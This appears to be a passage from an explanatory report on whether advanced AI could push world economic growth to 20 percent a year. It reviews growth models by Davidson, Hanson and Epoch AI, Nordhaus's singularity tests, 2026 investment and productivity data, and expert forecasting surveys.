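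Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated Will AI Progress Accelerate* is more cautious about software, putting the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for making more chips. *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity*, from the research group Epoch AI, argues that an explosion could be delayed because a thousand AI researchers working side by side may not finish a sequence of experiments a thousand times sooner. Faster AI progress would also have to get past bottlenecks in the rest of the economy before world output grew 20 percent a year.

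### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and judged how likely each was to prevent it, assuming that AI could replace most human labour.

| Objection | Their main reply | Likely to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The gains give governments and firms strong reasons to relax or evade the rules | Unlikely |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Use of land and energy could rise about a hundredfold | Unlikely |
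| Slow automation | Full automation should follow early automation within 30 to 40 years | Unlikely |
| AI too unreliable to use unsupervised | Machines could still do most tasks | Unlikely |
| Faulty growth statistics | Past errors have been small | Unlikely |
| Research harder than expected | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Preference for human services | Such services are too small a part of the economy | Very unlikely |
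| No acceleration from earlier inventions | None of them replaced labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Laws of physics | The limits are too far away | Very unlikely |

The reply on land and energy is convincing over the relevant period, because a hundredfold increase is enough for 25 years of growth at 20 percent, even if the economy never becomes more efficient. The reply on regulation cites Britain's attempts between the 1780s and the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans, and the government repealed them. But Britain was trying to keep technology from its rivals, which is different from a government restricting technology that its own voters dislike.

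Even if slow automation kept growth below 20 percent a year, growth could still be fast. If AI eventually raised output ten-thousandfold but took 80 years to do it, growth would average about 12 percent a year. Growth could still be explosive for part of that time, because when tasks depend on one another, most of the gain comes when machines take over the last few.

Even if each objection is unlikely to be right, the chance that at least one is right can be high. For nine independent objections, each with a 10 percent chance of being right, it would be 61 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections are not independent, since AI good enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. They estimate that if such AI arrives, the chance of explosive growth this century is about 50 percent, and they consider any estimate under 20 percent unreasonably low. Clancy's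 estimate of 10 to 20 percent is in the range they reject.

### Experiments and rules

Clancy expects many small bottlenecks to add up, though he doesn't claim that any one of them would be enough on its own. Some industries would be short of materials, others of data, and others of permission. Crops take time to grow, and diseases take time to progress. A robot may have to learn a trade as slowly as an apprentice does, because it gains experience no faster. The effects of some AI would also cancel out, as when rival advertisers or political parties use it against each other.

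Besiroglu replies that researchers with far more intelligence available could organize experiments differently. They could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later. AI could also plan more informative experiments and replace others with simulations. These methods work well for rockets and computer chips, but less well when researchers need to observe effects over time, such as whether a drug is still safe after ten years.

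On regulation, Besiroglu notes that the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, hobbyists could afford training a decade later that only the largest companies could afford in 2023, and governments would need extraordinary surveillance to stop them. But Clancy's examples are mostly rules about using technology, such as building permits, drug approvals and professional licences, which cheaper training would not remove.

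Besiroglu has a good test for claims about scarce materials. A resource can hold back growth only if it is vital, has no substitute even with much better technology, and is so scarce that even a determined effort could not increase its supply about tenfold. Neither Besiroglu nor Clancy names a material that clearly meets all three conditions. Clancy's best reply is that each of Besiroglu's solutions is plausible but speculative, and explosive growth would need most of them to work.

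### The historical trend as evidence

Even if AI restarts the loop, growth need not return to the old curve. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that when machines do all the work in production and research, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 18 percent, compared with 46 percent on Roodman's curve. At 18 percent per doubling, growth would take nearly 120 years to climb from 3 to 20 percent a year. For growth to get there sooner, AI would have to cause a large jump at the start, which is possible because factories can produce chips much faster than families can raise children. The size of that jump depends on how much AI workers cost and how many tasks they can do, and neither figure comes from the historical record.

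The historical record supports part of the theory. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions suggests that more potential inventors produce more technology, and the rise in growth since 1800 shows that a long period of slow growth can end. But the past century counts against a quick acceleration, because machines took over a large share of human work while growth in the leading economies stayed near 2 percent a year.

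A forecast of 20 percent growth a year now depends mainly on whether, and how soon, AI can do nearly all essential work, including physical work. Ten thousand years of acceleration give little reason to expect such growth without AI that capable, which would make it plausible even if the world economy had never accelerated before.

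## Would growth pass through 5 and 10 percent first?

A leap from 3 to 20 percent growth sounds far-fetched, even with very capable AI. A climb through 5 and then 10 percent is easier to believe, partly because it involves no sudden break with the past and would give people time to notice and respond. Unless growth jumps, it has to pass through those rates, so the important question is how long it would stay there. If growth followed curves fitted to history, it would take decades, but if a small automated sector outgrew everything else, it might take only a year or two.

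Paul Christiano gave the staged view a testable definition, which AI Impacts quotes. Under it, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and over some eight-year period before it first doubles within two. Doubling in eight years takes average growth of 9 percent a year, doubling in four takes 19 percent and doubling in two takes 41 percent. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, although the world economy has never grown that fast. He has given about a 30 percent chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it.

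Growth could skip the 5 and 10 percent stages if AI improved faster than firms adopted it. AI could hold growth near 10 percent for several years only if firms throughout the economy spent those years using systems too weak to cause explosive growth before switching to stronger ones.

### Stages on a smooth curve

On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before, so most of the time passes at the lower rates. The table shows how long each stage lasts in two cases from earlier sections. In the first, the growth rate rises 46 percent each time output doubles, as on Roodman's curve. In the second, it rises 18 percent, as it might if machines did all the work but ideas kept getting harder to find.

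| Rise in growth | Years at 46% per doubling | Years at 18% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3% to 5% | 24 | 56 |
| 5% to 10% | 18 | 42 |
| 10% to 20% | 9 | 21 |

We would have decades of warning in either case. Roodman's own simulations don't show this warning, because they skip the first stage and jump straight to growth of about 7 percent. Davidson built his growth multiplier model largely to remove that jump.

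### The growth multiplier model

The model starts from actual recent growth and projects forward by drawing at random from past changes in the growth rate. To measure those changes, Davidson splits the record since 5000 BCE into successive doublings of output, calculates average growth in each, and divides each rate by the one before to get a growth multiplier. The latest multiplier is 1.19, meaning that output grew 1.19 times as fast between 2000 and 2019 as between 1977 and 2000.

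A forecast multiplies the growth rate by a new random draw for each doubling. If growth is 4 percent and the first draw is 1.25, growth is 5 percent during the next doubling, which takes ln 2 / ln 1.05, or about 14 years. Draws below 1 slow growth, and a run with enough of them never explodes.

The average multiplier is about 1.4. If every draw had that value and growth started at 3 percent, the next doublings would go like this:

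| Doubling | Growth per year | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2% | 17 |
| Second | 5.9% | 12 |
| Third | 8.2% | 9 |
| Fourth | 11.5% | 6 |
| Fifth | 16.1% | 5 |
| Sixth | 22.6% | 3 |

Growth would spend about 21 years between 5 and 10 percent and 11 years between 10 and 20 percent.

Davidson's preferred version uses periods in which output grows 1.6-fold, and it draws recent multipliers more often than old ones. The weight falls by a tenth for each halving of output going back in time, so an observation from 1940 counts 73 percent as much as one from 2000, one from 1820 counts 53 percent, and one from 3000 BCE counts 23 percent. This version's median date for growth above 30 percent is 2093, 50 years later than Roodman's.

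Most of the delay comes from starting at the actual growth rate. Without any extra weight on recent data, the median is 2084, about 40 years after Roodman's date of 2043. In Roodman's model, growth rises both because the economy gets bigger and because growth returns to a curve that it has recently fallen below. Davidson's model includes only the first effect. It treats the economy's current growth rate as normal, so one slow period lowers growth in every later period.

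He thinks this goes too far, and would prefer a model in which the effect of a slow period gradually fades. That would put the date between the two medians. But the record gives little support for such a return, because actual growth has fallen further and further behind Roodman's curve since about 1980.

The choice of period length and weighting also moves the median date for 30 percent growth:

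| Weight kept per halving of output | Output doubles each period | Output grows 1.6-fold | Output grows 1.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all data equal) | 2071 | 2084 | 2087 |
| 0.9 | 2075 | 2093 | 2108 |
| 0.8 | 2090 | 2130 | 2170 |
| 0.7 | 2105 | 2274 | 3756 |

Davidson distrusts periods in which output grows less than 1.5-fold. The ancient figures are too far apart to show such small steps, and the modern ones would reflect business cycles. A rise in growth during a business cycle soon reverses, but a model that draws each change independently can't reproduce that reversal, so it exaggerates how far growth is likely to move.

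He also considers weights of 0.8 or lower unreasonable, because they rely so heavily on the past fifty years. That seems too strict for 0.8, which still gives 1940 half the weight of 2000. Anyone who thinks the demographic transition changed how growth works has good reason to discount the older data at least that much. The model makes no other allowance for the transition, which means many of its draws come from a time when higher output still led to more people.

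The model gives a 15 percent chance that explosive growth never comes only because it adds each draw to the list of past multipliers, so that a simulated slowdown makes further slowdowns more likely. Davidson defends this feature by arguing that five slow periods in a row should change anyone's forecast of the sixth. When he removed it, the median date moved only from 2093 to 2090, but the chance of no explosion fell from about 15 percent to zero. The model is therefore more useful for showing how much Roodman's date depends on that initial jump than for estimating whether growth will explode.

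### A fast sector in a slow economy

Historical curves treat the world economy as a single unit. If AI drives the acceleration, the acceleration will probably start in a few industries, and the periods of 5 and 10 percent growth could then be much shorter.

Suppose an automated sector produces 1 percent of world output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows 2 percent. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share of output. In the first year that is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or about 3.0 percent. The automated sector's share then rises to 1.9 percent, and growth in the second year is 3.9 percent. Over the next four years, growth is 5.7, 8.9, 14.7 and 24.2 percent. Growth is between 5 and 10 percent for only two years and between 10 and 20 percent for one.

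If the sector grew more slowly, the stages would last longer. At 30 percent a year, the sector would need about ten years to lift total growth to 5 percent. Total growth would then take five years to rise from 5 to 10 percent and six more to reach 20 percent.

Christiano reasons similarly. He imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. When it makes up a tenth of output, it adds about 5 percentage points to growth, and a year or two later it adds 10.

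The example assumes that a unit of the sector's output keeps its value however much the sector produces, but prices usually fall when supply doubles every year. Statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it, so falling prices reduce the sector's weight in total output. The table repeats the example with the sector's prices falling at different yearly rates relative to other prices.

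| Year | No fall | 29% fall | 49% fall | 74% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 5.7% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 24.2% | 7.1% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

With a 29 percent fall, the climb takes twice as long, and growth does not reach 24 percent until the eleventh year. With a 49 percent fall, spending on the sector grows only as fast as spending on everything else, so its share stays at 1 percent and total growth stays at 3 percent, even though the sector still doubles its production every year. With steeper falls, the sector contributes less and less to total growth, which is the bottleneck problem again. The four columns represent different degrees of substitution, from the first, where the sector's products can replace everything else perfectly, to the last, where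 they can do so only very poorly.

The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years and barely affect output until it was close to transforming the economy. World output would then take off abruptly despite the gradual progress in AI. A comment on the post replies that if AI output triples every year and can fully replace human output, the world economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to 100 percent of human output. Together with ordinary growth in human output, this more than doubles the economy, so Christiano's four-year doubling comes first. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the four-year doubling would not come first.

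An economy can pass that kind of test without a long period of intermediate growth. In the first column of the table, output completes an eight-year doubling during the seventh year, before it first doubles within two years. But growth averages 9 percent over those eight years only because a few years of extraordinary growth follow several ordinary ones.

### Published paths

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argues that growth would climb slowly because of how saving responds to better technology. While good investments are scarce, better technology mainly leads people to save a larger share of their resources, and returns stay modest. Once saving nears its limit, better technology raises returns instead, and growth can become very fast. To cause this, a technology would have to improve the worst investment that anyone still makes, so it would need to be useful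 almost everywhere. Even free electricity would do little at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery.

Hanson doubts that a single technology could do this quickly, but he thinks that all new technologies together might do it in about a century and a half. With his values for impatience (3 percent a year), aversion to risk and population growth (1.4 percent a year), his equations give

total growth = 1.6x/(1 − x) percent a year

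where x is the share of capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the share of the return that investors keep. He puts x at 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. If it kept rising at that pace, growth would reach 5 percent around 2034, 10 percent around 2086 and 20 percent around 2118, and would become infinite in the 2150s.

That path has long intermediate stages, but the world does not seem to be on it. Population grew about 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s and output per person about 2.4 percent. In Hanson's equations those figures imply an x of about 65 percent, slightly lower than in 1995.

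Hanson's 2001 model deals with AI directly. It separates computers from other capital and assumes that computers become twice as productive every two years. According to Davidson, growth in the model can rise from 4.3 to 45 percent a year when computers take over all human labour. A simpler version of Davidson's shows what lies between such extremes. With a fixed workforce, long-run growth is

c·a/(1 − c)

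where a is the rate at which technology makes capital more productive and c is capital's share of production. Suppose a is 3 percent, capital's share starts at 0.4, labour's share is 0.5 and land accounts for the rest. As machines take over labour's work, its share passes to capital.

| Part of labour's work that machines take over | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 5.6% |
| Three quarters | 10% |
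| 90% | 17% |
| All | 27% |

Growth could stay at any rate in the table. If automation stopped at three quarters, for example, growth would remain at 10 percent, and there would be no reason to expect 20. This assumes that enough capital can always make up for scarce labour.

Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) gives a much faster path. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that its default run has the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. In that run, growth can pass 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, but growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

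The speed comes largely from investment. In the model, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is about $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of world output and 50 times the largest commitment that Potlogea and Ho mention. Investing that much can make sense in the model because workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that income. Nobody invested on that scale, so the model's dates mean little. Potlogea and Ho present its results as qualitative lessons, not precise forecasts.

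The link between automation and growth is more informative. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6 between tasks. With that value, the formula from the previous section implies that automating 30 percent of tasks can eventually raise output at most about 2.5-fold. That would be enough for six years of growth at 20 percent instead of 3 percent. To grow at 20 percent for longer, the economy would have to keep automating more tasks.

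Epoch AI also made a more cautious version by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers do not move to other tasks. In this version, growth is 12 percent, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak, when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. Explosive growth still arrives near full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should not be confident either way about whether explosive growth will happen.

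The middle stages could also be short because growth rises steeply just before it explodes. In Davidson and colleagues' model of linked research fields (National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155), growth explodes once the combined feedback from better technology and higher output overcomes diminishing returns to research. The simpler research model from the previous section has the same kind of threshold and shows how growth behaves just below it. If machines do the same share c of the work in production and research, and ideas get harder to find at the rate assumed there (φ = −2), long-run growth per person is proportional to 1/(3 − 4c). Suppose growth is 2 percent when c is 0.4.

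| Share of work that machines do | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.575 | 4% |
| 0.61 | 5% |
| 0.68 | 10% |
| 0.715 | 20% |
| 0.75 or more | no steady rate (growth explodes) |

The first half of the extra automation raises growth by only two percentage points. All the rates from 5 percent upwards fall within the last 14 points of automation. If automation advanced at an even pace, the economy would move through that range quickly, although actual growth would lag behind these long-run rates because capital and technology take time to build up. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that ends in a singularity within six years, growth must pass through every intermediate rate in that time.

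### What 5 or 10 percent growth would prove

World growth came close to 5 percent a year in the 1960s and then slowed. Much of that growth came from a rising population and from poorer countries catching up, and neither could have taken growth to 20 percent. China grew by nearly 10 percent a year for decades without reaching 20 percent. So growth of 5 or 10 percent would be much better evidence that 20 percent is coming if it were growth in output per person in the richest countries.

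Even at the frontier, automation could produce a boom that fades. Suppose machines took over a third of all tasks and displaced workers moved into the others. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output would rise at most 2.25-fold. With ordinary growth of 3 percent a year added, the economy would grow about 7 percent a year if the automation took 20 years, and nearly 12 percent a year if it took ten. Growth would return to 3 percent once automation stopped. Davidson makes the same point about models in which every task is essential.

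How much such a boom should change a forecast depends on how often growth reaches the same rate without going further. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that growth will reach 20 percent a year, and that three in ten of the futures where it doesn't would still include a spell of 5 percent growth. Seeing 5 percent growth would raise that chance to about 45 percent. If only one in ten of those other futures included 10 percent growth, seeing it would raise the chance to about 71 percent. These inputs are invented, but 10 percent growth at the frontier would be stronger evidence than 5 percent because fewer temporary causes could produce it.

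Davidson's own probabilities imply a stronger link between fast growth and explosive growth. He gives about a 30 percent chance to explosive growth in output per person beginning before 2100, and only 8 percent to growth above 5 percent that never becomes explosive. Growth therefore becomes explosive in about four in five of the futures where it is fast. But the 8 percent excludes booms that last 20 years or less, which would look the same at first.

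He also expects that if an unforeseen bottleneck prevents an explosion, it will probably take effect only after growth has passed 5 percent, because large countries have grown faster than that before and because 5 percent is much closer to today's frontier growth of 2 percent than to 30 percent. He concedes that the bottleneck may already be slowing growth at the frontier.

The make-up of growth would be a better guide than the rate to whether growth will keep rising. In the two-sector example, growth of 5.7 percent rises to 8.9 percent the following year if prices hold steady, but only to 7.1 percent if they fall 29 percent a year. If the sector's share of spending stopped rising, growth would stop rising too. A rising share, together with machines doing kinds of work they could not do before, would be a reason to expect faster growth. Without those signs, a boom is more likely to fade.

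Ordinary growth today is weak evidence against an explosion within a few years. In the example with constant prices, the economy grows 3.0 percent in one year and 24 percent five years later. Total growth would look normal in that first year, even though the automated sector's revenue would already be doubling every year.

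## Do current data or forecasts point to such growth?

Overall economic growth may look ordinary until a few years before it explodes, so economists have looked for signs that would appear sooner. US data for 2026 show an investment boom and a rising share of income going to capital, but output and productivity growth have not broken from their trends. In the most detailed recent survey, the typical economist, forecaster and AI expert all expect growth far below 20 percent a year, even if AI becomes very capable.

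### Nordhaus's tests

In Nordhaus's model, computers and software replace scarcer inputs until growth rises without limit, and he tested for signs of this process. The table combines the tests in his January 2017 draft with two more, on capital prices and wages, from a forum post's summary of *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the article published in 2021.

| Measure | What should happen as a singularity approaches | What US data showed |
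|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to tell |
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100 percent | Rose about half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
| Price of capital goods | Falls very fast | Fell slowly, except for computers |
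| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Fell slowly after 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100 percent | Rose slowly |
| Wages | Growth speeds up | Growth slowed |
| Productivity outside the information industries | Speeds up, if official figures miss the gains from computers | No broad acceleration |

Only the two shares moved as the model predicts, and Nordhaus projected both forward. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the period used to measure the trend. In his simulation, that share goes with 20 percent growth. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

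He also checked whether American consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would raise growth even without a singularity. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, they shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Hanson commented on an early version of the paper in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*. He notes that the data contradict four of its six predictions, and that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below 1, which would rule out the mechanism. He adds that many other models of a singularity are possible, and asks whether anyone can find a simple one that fits the data better. The task models described earlier are a partial answer, because slow productivity growth does not contradict them.

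### Could the tests give a warning in time?

In the published introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus calls his conclusion tentative and says the tests can give early warning of a singularity. That depends on how suddenly the trends might change. At half a percentage point a year, capital's share takes about 80 years to rise from 40 to 80 percent. If AI began to replace workers widely and the share rose two points a year, the same rise would take 20 years. A trend measured before such AI existed cannot show which will happen.

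Readers of the forum post disagreed about how much the results prove. One accepted them as evidence against an early singularity and, on economic arguments alone, put the chance of one by 2100 at less than half. The discussion also includes the objection that Nordhaus used a small amount of short-run data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology would change. This is a fair objection to his dates, but it matters less for his tests, because capital's share would have to rise a long way before growth reached 20 percent, and that rise would be visible in the data.

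The negative result for the ratio of capital to output may not be evidence against accelerating growth, because the ratio could move either way. It could rise at first, if computers and robots pile up before they raise output much, and fall later as each machine produces more and more. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates the tests every month, leaves the ratio out for this reason. It also leaves out the elasticity of substitution and the gains missing from official statistics, because the lab has no timely and reliable measures of them.

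### The tests in 2026

The lab keeps Nordhaus's other three indicators and adds several of its own, such as interest rates and energy use. These were its ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
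| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |
| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation, though it rates the evidence from two indicators as strong. For each indicator, it estimates a trend from data up to 2019, then calculates how unusual the latest figures would be if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It counts a result in the top 5 percent of simulated outcomes as strong evidence and one in the next 15 percent as mild. An indicator can therefore be rated strong just by continuing to rise as it did before, which is how the lab describes both of its strong indicators.

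Six of the twelve indicators rated mild or strong, compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But three of those six measure nearly the same thing, the growing share of software and computers in what businesses own. The indicators most relevant to the question, growth in output and productivity, were all neutral. Phil Trammell, a researcher at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, wrote in the June version of the lab's tracker that the macroeconomic data still showed little evidence of rapid automation.

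One fast quarter would do little to change that. If the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4 percent for a quarter, output would rise only about 1 percent in those three months. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from an American think tank, used growth since late 2020 to estimate how fast a quarter would have to be to suggest a break with the recent pattern. It concluded that a single quarter at a 10 percent annual rate would be compelling evidence of a break, but one at 5 percent would not. The period includes the rebound from the pandemic, which widens the normal range, but 4 percent would be unremarkable by most standards.

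Productivity is a better test, because output can also rise when more people work. In July the Stanford lab saw no break in labour productivity growth, but earlier in the year the figures had looked more promising. Fortune (2026) reports that the lab's director, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, estimated productivity growth of about 2.7 percent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. The government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, so added workers explained less of the year's growth than previously thought. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that companies were starting to benefit from their investment in AI.

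AI could explain the whole improvement only if it made people much more productive while they used it. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. If the share rose by the same amount again in the second half of the year, AI would have had to raise output by about 40 percent in those extra hours to add 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth. Some tasks show gains that large, but an average gain of 40 percent across all uses would be surprising, since most people used AI for separate tasks such as drafting text. Even if AI did explain the whole improvement, productivity growth would have to rise about sevenfold from its 2025 rate to approach 20 percent.

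Labour's share of income has fallen as capital's has risen, which is the direction Nordhaus's model predicts. But capital's share was already rising before today's AI existed, and the lab reports that this trend has continued without speeding up.

### Building data centres and using them

AI can raise output in two ways that are easy to confuse. Companies' spending on data centres counts as output as soon as builders and chipmakers do the work. AI may also let people produce more per hour, and only this second effect could keep growth high for long.

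The spending is very large. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capital spending (billions of dollars) | As a share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

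Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of US output in the late 1990s. This is only roughly comparable to the five companies' spending, because they also spend abroad and on things other than AI.

Spending adds to growth only while it is rising. The increase forecast for 2026 equals about 1.2 percent of US output, so it could add at most about 1.2 percentage points to growth that year. If spending then stayed at its new level, it would add nothing to growth the year after. Much of the money goes to imported equipment, which counts as other countries' output. Wachter and Wachter report that US output rose 2.2 percent over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, and that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of that rise, or roughly 0.4 percentage points.

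More of the spending counts toward growth for the world as a whole than for a single country, because one country's imports are another's output. But the entire increase in spending from 2025 to 2026 is less than half a percent of world output. A construction boom of this size can raise growth, but it could not bring it anywhere near 20 percent.

The spending could still serve as a forecast, since companies would not risk so much money unless they expected large returns. Wachter and Wachter use this reasoning to work out what companies must believe. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the investment planned up to 2027. That rise alone would add about 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. If further jumps of the same size follow, the extra growth could reach 58 points by 2030, or about 12 points a year if spread over four years. Their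 average for long-run growth is about 7 percent a year, with a wide range.

This figure is far above most economists' forecasts but well below 20 percent. It also depends on the companies being right on average. Investors in telecommunications made a similar bet in the late 1990s, and many of them lost their money.

Interest rates are another way to infer what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates. The Stanford lab's rating for real interest rates moved from neutral in June to mild in July. But rates may be a weak signal of expected growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth of 7 percent raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because the outcome is so uncertain that people still want safe assets.

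### What experts expect

The most comprehensive survey of expert opinion that Davidson could find on growth up to 2100 gave almost no support to predictions of explosive growth. The experts' mean forecast for growth in world output per person was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Every expert thought there was at least a 90 percent chance that growth would average less than 5 percent a year.

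The survey has three weaknesses as evidence on explosive growth. The organizers showed the experts growth figures for 1900 to 2000, but nothing about AI or the longer acceleration. They did not ask about outcomes that the experts considered less than 10 percent likely. The experts rated their own expertise in the subject at only 6 out of 10 on average.

Because the question asks about average growth over many decades, the answers may also fail to show a late explosion in growth. If output per person grew 2 percent a year for 80 years and then 30 percent a year for ten, the average over the 90 years would be 4.8 percent. An expert who expected this could still have answered "below 5 percent", though the mean of 2.1 percent suggests that few experts expected it.

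*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey that is directly about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists, AI experts from companies and policy institutes, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public forecast US growth, first without any assumption about AI progress and then assuming that progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The survey took about eight hours on average.

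In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth for 2045 to 2049.

| Group | People | Forecast overall | Forecast if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
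|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The typical economist expected the American economy to grow about as fast as it did in the decades after the Second World War, even if machines had been better than people at most tasks for about 15 years. Economists most often said this was because new technology takes time to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

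A few AI experts expected growth well above 10 percent, much higher than the median forecasts. But Karger and colleagues capped forecasts at 10 percent when they combined them into a single distribution, so the combined results can't be used to estimate the likelihood of 20 percent growth. The sample is also small and may be unrepresentative, since only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI experts contacted completed the survey. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region made little difference.

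The rapid scenario also assumes less automation than the theory of explosive growth requires. In the scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, but in many growth models the last few tasks to be automated limit output. An economist who accepted those models could forecast 3.5 percent growth for the rapid scenario and much faster growth for an economy in which machines did everything. But the economists explained their forecasts mainly by slow adoption and shortages, which would also delay complete automation.

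### Low and high estimates

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred, largely because they are based on different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. For example, a saving of 14 percent on 5 percent of the work gives 0.7 percent. His estimate is low because he judged that most of the tasks AI could help with were of little value, or that AI could not yet do them reliably.

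Other estimates for similar AI are higher but still modest. According to Karger and colleagues, the OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade in the countries most exposed to it. A model from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School projects that AI will raise output by a total of 1.5 percent by 2035. By contrast, in the economist Anton Korinek's model of an economy where machines can do all human work, productivity can grow more than 18 percent a year.

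These figures conflict less than they appear to, because Acemoglu could be right about the AI of 2024 and Korinek about machines that can do everything. Acemoglu's estimate is weak evidence against explosive growth later in the century, and it is already out of date as a guide to what AI can do. It is still a useful reminder that an impressive technology may affect only a small part of the economy.

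Davidson puts the probability of growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 at more than 10 percent in the main text of his study and at about 30 percent in an appendix. The two figures are consistent if the first is a minimum. His colleague Cotra estimated about a 50 percent chance of AI that drives growth of 20 to 30 percent a year by 2050, and about an 80 percent chance by 2100. Davidson began his study partly to check whether economics gave strong reasons to reject such high numbers, and concluded that it did not.

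That conclusion is much weaker than agreement with Cotra. Potlogea and Ho call someone extremely sceptical if they put the chance of 30 percent growth this century below 1 percent, and extremely bullish if they put it above 99 percent. Davidson's minimum and Cotra's 80 percent both lie between those limits, so rejecting both extremes does not resolve most of the disagreement.

### What the record of AI forecasts shows

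Forecasters have sometimes greatly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13 percent by mid-2022, but it was about 50 percent.

This is one reason to distrust the probabilities that Karger's participants gave to rapid progress, which averaged 14 percent among economists and 12.6 percent among superforecasters. But revising those probabilities would change their growth forecasts little. If the median economist became certain that progress would be rapid, their growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about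 how soon it would arrive.

People who underestimate AI may also underestimate its economic effects, but test scores cannot show whether they do, because AI can get much better at mathematics without changing how much a country produces.

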